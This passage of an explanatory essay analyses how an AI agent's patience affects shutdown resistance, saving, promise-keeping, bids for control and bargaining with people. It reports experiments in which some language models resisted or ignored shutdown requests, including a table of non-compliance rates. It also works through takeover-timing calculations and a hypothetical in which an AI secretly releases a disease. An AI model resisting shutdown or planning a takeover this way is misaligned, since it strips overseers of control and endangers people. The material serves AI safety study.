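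A neutral agent also refuses to interfere only when interfering would set back its goals. It would lock out inspectors if doing so raised output in runs of every length, even though this also made shutdown harder. Similarly, the trained language models changed the shutdown time in 95 to 100% of answers when doing so also improved their work. Thornley's proposal therefore depends on people making sure that tampering always sets back the agent's goals at least slightly.

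In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers conceded that neutrality also doesn't rule out building other agents if they would help in runs of every length. But the researcher said that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was building.

### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether these theorems support the fear that people could not shut down an AI system about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argues that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

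A request to shut down can change an agent's choice in two ways. It gives an agent that wants to avoid terrible outcomes evidence that carrying on may lead to one. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will care whether it obeys, so it won't meet Thornley's condition that tampering doesn't matter in itself. Thorstad accepts that it may be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but he thinks failing to do so is very different from building agents that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

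This is a good objection to treating the theorems as predictions about every capable agent, but it is weaker against the link between patience and resistance, because respect for people's wishes has to outweigh what the agent expects to gain by resisting. Suppose an agent discovers 100 facts at every step and counts ignoring a shutdown request as a loss of 2,000 facts. If it could ignore the request and then run forever, its later discoveries would be worth 900 facts at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. The agent would therefore shut down at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99, even though it respects the request equally in both cases. The objection also fails for an objective that gives people's wishes no weight, unless the request tells the agent something about its own prospects.

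Thorstad also criticises a theorem that uses patience differently. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. Like Turner and colleagues, they swap rewards between states, here between shutdown and a state the agent can keep returning to. If shutdown was the best choice before the swap and γ is high enough, shutdown is no longer the best choice afterwards, because the agent would collect the shutdown reward only once but the other state's reward repeatedly. They conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown by assuming that it is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. Thorstad replies, much as he does to Turner and colleagues, that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it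 has never seen one.

His last criticism is that a neutral agent gives up value. If a short run yields 2 coins and a long one yields 1,000, an agent that splits its choices evenly collects 501 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 1,000. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same time.

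The loss arises when the agent controls how long it runs. If people decide, they can choose the longer run, and a neutral agent will make full use of the time. The loss is harder to avoid when an agent must keep itself running, like a robot that has to recharge its battery, unless developers can train it to treat a flat battery differently from a shutdown.

### How often current models keep working

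The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who told models partway through a set of maths problems that they were about to shut down. Thorstad reports that three of the thirteen models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. In later tests by researchers at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Much of the original behaviour therefore seems to have come from unclear or conflicting instructions.

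*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models in more varied settings. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and checked whether the model stopped. In the main tests, the model could verify that the request came from its real operator. Across seven models, 0.8% of responses didn't comply on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers.

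The next table gives the results for command-line tasks. The last column shows how often models wrongly stopped when a fake request to stop was hidden in a file or other data.

| Model | Didn't comply, could verify | Didn't comply, couldn't verify | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
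| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Many failures look more like caution about strangers than a wish to stay on. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the shutdown requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. But in the conversations with developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was real, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain them all. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason.

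An agent can want to finish a task without having a long horizon, and an impatient agent might even be more reluctant to stop just before the end. Biyani and colleagues also didn't test whether agents would prevent people from requesting a shutdown, the case in which Thornley expects patience to matter.

Biyani and colleagues varied how far into a task the request arrived and found no consistent pattern across the three settings. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* varies the possible shutdown times and their probabilities. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) offers models extra points in exchange for a shutdown whose length ranges from none to the longest imaginable. None of these studies varies how much weight the model gives to later outcomes, so Thornley's link between patience and resistance remains untested in language models. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model with different discount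 factors and measuring how much of its score each copy gives up to delay a shutdown.

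## Saving, waiting and cooperating with people

A patient agent that never resists shutdown can still gain power over people by saving more than they do. Its patience can also make it a more reliable partner, because it has more to lose from breaking an agreement, but only while people can penalize it for doing so.

### How patience compounds

Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and earn equal returns. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their spending always adds the same amount to their reward. Each does best by spending a share 1−γ of its wealth each period and investing the rest, where γ is its discount factor. If the first investor has γ = 0.99, it spends 1%, and if the second has γ = 0.96, it spends 4%. After t periods, the first is (0.99/0.96)ᵗ times as rich as the second, or about 22 times as rich after 100 periods and about 470 times after 200.

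Mortality alone could produce this gap. If a person and a machine both have a time-preference factor of 0.99 per year, and the person also has a 3% yearly chance of dying, the person's γ is 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.96. A person who cares about heirs would save more than a γ of 0.96 implies, and a machine that expects its developer to replace it would save less than a γ of 0.99 implies.

The economist Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient people would end up owning a society's capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980, using a model in which the most patient households eventually own all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. The model assumes that discount rates never change and that nobody seizes or redistributes savings. It applies less well to a world where AI systems can't legally own anything, though an agent that manages a company's money can still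 reinvest it.

Agents that value every batch equally, like the factory agent, save either everything or nothing. At a 5% yearly return, an agent with γ = 0.96 does best to reinvest everything for as long as it can, because 1.05 × 0.96 is above 1, while an agent with γ = 0.95 spends everything at once, because 1.05 × 0.95 is below 1.

People have argued online about whether to give AI systems a high discount rate for this reason. One participant said that agents with low discount rates would come to determine almost the entire future. Another agreed and wanted designers to build in a high rate, because very patient agents are hard to control through market incentives. A critic answered that if people controlled a machine through trade, it would soon own everything and they would have nothing left to bargain with. Someone replied that an impatient machine would spend its earnings instead of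 investing them.

The critic's stronger point was that a machine much more powerful than people would prevail over them whatever its discount rate, so designers should concentrate on its goals. A steep discount rate does slow the agent's accumulation of resources, but it also keeps next year's penalties from influencing its decisions.

### When a patient agent keeps an agreement

Suppose the factory agent has promised the residents downstream that it will filter its waste. If it breaks the promise, it gains 100 once but loses 10 in every later period because of how the residents respond, for example by refusing to supply the factory. The discounted loss is 10γ/(1−γ), which is at least 100 when γ is at least 10/11, or about 0.909. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore keeps the promise, and one with γ = 0.9 breaks it.

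This result depends on the residents noticing the breach and staying able to respond:

- **They may not notice.** If they have only a 60% chance of finding out, γ must be at least 0.943.
- **They may lose their power to respond.** If there is a 10% chance each period that they permanently lose it, the expected cost is at most 90, so even an agent that doesn't discount breaks the promise.
- **The agent may know when its run ends.** Once fewer than ten later periods remain, the cost can't reach 100, and the agent breaks the promise at any γ.

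A breach can also remove the people who would have imposed a penalty for it. If the agent can take over the residents' land and the local court at the same time, it faces no later penalty, so patience gives it no reason to hold back.

### When to bid for control

A misaligned agent that plans to take control from people has to choose when to try. Suppose it would succeed 20% of the time if it tried now and 60% of the time if it waited five years. Failure or replacement leaves it with nothing, and control is worth the same from whatever date it begins. If h is the yearly risk of replacement, the agent waits when

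0.6 × [γ(1−h)]⁵ > 0.2

| γ per year | The agent waits if its yearly risk of replacement is below |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | It never waits |
| 0.9 | 10.8% |
| 0.99 | 18.9% |
| 1 | 19.7% |

A patient agent can therefore act early. With a 5% chance of being replaced each month, or about 46% a year, even an agent that doesn't discount would try at once if its successor would not pursue the same goal. An agent whose position is secure has reason to wait, so five years of good behaviour would not show that it had no such plan.

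*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the Thucydides trap, an idea from the study of war, to AI. If people expect an AI system to overtake them, they have a reason to shut it down while they still can. That raises h, which gives the system a reason to attack sooner. Salib and Goldstein add that time to plan helps an attacker only as long as it can still strike first.

Whether the agent bids for control also depends on what it gets by cooperating. If cooperating gives it 30% of what control would, it prefers to cooperate now, while a bid has a 20% chance of success. If that chance rises to 60% in five years, it will then prefer to bid. An agreement that satisfies the agent today can therefore fail later, even if its objective and patience stay the same.

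### Paying risk-averse agents

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes making cooperation attractive to agents by changing how they value resources. A risk-neutral agent values resources in proportion to their amount. If such an agent has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent an attempt. If it also thought there was only a 51% chance that people would keep their promise, they would have to offer about 98% of the universe.

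A risk-averse agent gains less from each extra dollar than from the one before, so it might take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100. The paper recommends training agents towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. The function never rises above 1, however large w becomes. With α = 0.01, the calculation goes as follows:

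1. Successful rebellion is worth almost exactly 1, so an even chance of it is worth 0.5.
2. A 51% chance of receiving a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. The payment is worth more than rebellion when x is above about $394.

If the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year, people could pay it this amount as a lasting wage of about 10 cents a day. At a discount rate of 1% a year, about one cent a day would be enough, because a more patient agent places a higher present value on the same lasting wage. Patience doesn't make the risk-neutral agent cheaper to pay, because it raises the value of permanent control as much as the value of a permanent wage.

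The total cost depends on how much running copies of a model care about payments to one another. People need to pay only one copy if each cares as much about payments to the others as about its own. If each cares only about itself, people need to pay every copy, which would cost about $100,000 a day for a million copies. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every copy, and paying far more than the minimum in case developers misjudge how risk-averse or trusting the agents are.

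The proposal also leaves a wide margin for error in training. With α at 0.000001, an agent is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, yet a payment worth about $3.94 million, equivalent to a wage of about $1,000 a day, would still stop it from rebelling. An agent that is too risk-averse, however, might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

Paying an agent to cooperate fails if the agent is more confident of winning than of being paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that this may be true of extremely powerful systems, but expects weaker ones to come first, possibly as earlier stages of the same system in training. A weaker system might suspect that an apparent opportunity to win was a test. People could pay it to reveal that its goals were misaligned, or to do safety research before the stronger systems arrived.

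Developers can't yet count on instilling this attitude reliably, as they would need to. In the tests of time preference described earlier, some models chose differently between payments when the order of the options was swapped, so an agent's answers to a questionnaire about gambles would be weak evidence of how it would act when it could take over. A wage also gives an agent no reason to avoid damage that nobody will trace to it.

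### Trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage done to them, which corporations already have. They begin with a game between people and an AI system whose goals differ from theirs. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both get more if neither attacks than if both do.

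Threatening the AI system with punishment wouldn't change this, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small deals that courts can enforce, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side's total is more than the 5,000 from attacking.

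That figure ignores discounting, which can make any number of exchanges insufficient, because an endless series is worth only about 3/(1−γ). At γ = 0.999 per exchange, trading for ever is worth 3,000, and the agent attacks. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed, but here that is true only if γ is above 0.9994, which makes endless trade worth more than 5,000.

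Even then, each side may attack if it fears that the other will. The table shows the minimum probability the agent must assign to people trading peacefully before it will do the same.

| γ per exchange | Value of trading for ever | Needed chance that people trade peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 4% |

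A patient agent thus needs less trust, and frequent trade also helps. With one exchange a day, the required 0.9994 per exchange is only about 0.80 per year, which many agents might meet. But any chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience, and a daily risk of 0.1% is enough to make the agent attack. Salib and Goldstein note that their result also requires the number of exchanges to be open-ended. If both sides know which exchange is the last, neither has future trade to protect then, so cooperation can fail in that exchange and, by the same reasoning, in each earlier one.

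The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. In one randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Unlike humans and AI agents, Israelis and Palestinians have similar bodies and lifespans, and neither group can copy itself.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system could spend an hour either on research worth 1,000 to it or on repairing servers. If a person can do the repair in a day for 100, the system gains 900 by hiring the person, even though it would have done the repair faster. The argument fails if energy limits what the system can do and people use too much of it to stay alive,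 or if the system can cheaply build a robot for the job.

Rights could also make an AI system more dangerous, because a system patient enough to keep trading would also save. It might trade peacefully for decades and attack once it no longer needs people. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack almost at once, so giving it rights would at worst delay the conflict. They concede that people might have some chance of winning the earlier conflict but none of winning the later one.

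To prevent this, they would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. The law could also forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. Courts can fine a system that owns property, which gives them a suitable penalty even for minor offences. People could also build defences that make an attack more harmful to the AI that launches it, such as a shutdown mechanism that works only some of the time or a way to cripple the production of advanced chips. These measures address the right danger, but someone would have to enforce them for decades against an AI whose wealth was growing faster than anyone else's.

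Newer proposals differ on how much power people should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a contract that would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need to exist. In response to the worry that a superintelligent system might accept the contract only at first, it argues that AI systems would also want the contract's protection against one another. That gives them a reason to keep some contract, but not necessarily one that includes people. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights can coexist with a temporary off-switch, as opposed to permanent deletion, and that a system with rights may be more willing to accept a pause. A patient agent would lose little by being paused, provided it trusts people to restart it.

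### Whether AI systems would build successors

An agent might try to escape its dependence on people by building a more capable version of itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that most agents able to do this would have good reasons not to. The new system might have different goals and push its maker aside, which is the same danger human developers face.

In one of his examples, training rewards an AI system for making paper clips, but the system learns to value bending metal. It builds a stronger system and trains it with the same reward. The new system discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting instead. It makes more paper clips but fails by its maker's standards. The first system could avoid some of this trouble by making exact copies of itself, unless each copy valued only the metal it bent itself, in which case the copies would compete.

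Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later be able to control what their successors want. If so, they would prefer to stay at roughly human ability until they had solved the problem of control, which would give people time to solve it first.

An agent will still hold back from building a successor only if the danger outweighs the gain. Suppose the successor would achieve ten times as much per year as its maker, with an even chance of sharing its maker's goal. The average is five times as much, so a risk-neutral agent that could build the successor immediately would do so at any γ. Now suppose ten years of research would raise the chance of a shared goal to 90%. Counting what the agent achieves while it waits, an agent with γ = 0.99 waits only if its yearly risk of replacement, before and after building, is below about 6%.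 Developers who replace models often would therefore weaken the restraint that Salib predicts.

It might also not be enough for most agents to hold back. Critics have pointed out online that if 99 out of 100 agents refuse to build a successor, the remaining one can still build it, and that developers already use their models to help create the next ones. Salib thinks AI systems might coordinate better than people do, for example by showing each other their code, and might even sabotage human research to stop developers from building stronger systems. This might slow progress, but people would have lost control over whether to build those systems.

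### Bargaining with a stronger party

People can lose most of what they have without anyone breaking an agreement. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, two equally strong sides could fight a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40%. But if the AI side has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 72% and people expect 8%, so an agreement can leave people with barely more than 8%. If the AI side becomes 99% sure of winning and war would destroy only 1%, people can count on about 1%.

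A critic of AI property rights argued online that such bargains amount to extortion, and that people would be offered worse terms as they grew weaker. The critic also described a harm that bargaining can't prevent. Suppose an AI system would double its wealth if the people managing a contract fell ill and died. It could secretly release a disease, with a 40% chance that it would be caught and lose everything. On average it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth, so a risk-neutral system would go ahead. The system can't fall ill itself, and it can't threaten to release the disease without giving itself away. A sufficiently risk-averse system would refuse, because it would value the extra wealth much less than the wealth it already has.

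The defender in that debate answered that people would also matter less as they grew weaker. Few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who don't stand in their way. That reduces the danger of a deliberate attack, but not the danger that people die as a side effect.

The defender also suggested that AI systems might support rules protecting weaker agents, because each system could one day be weaker than its successors. This reason would appeal most to a patient agent that expected to last long enough to need the protection. But such a rule could cover outdated AI systems and leave out people, who by then might be unable to insist on being included.
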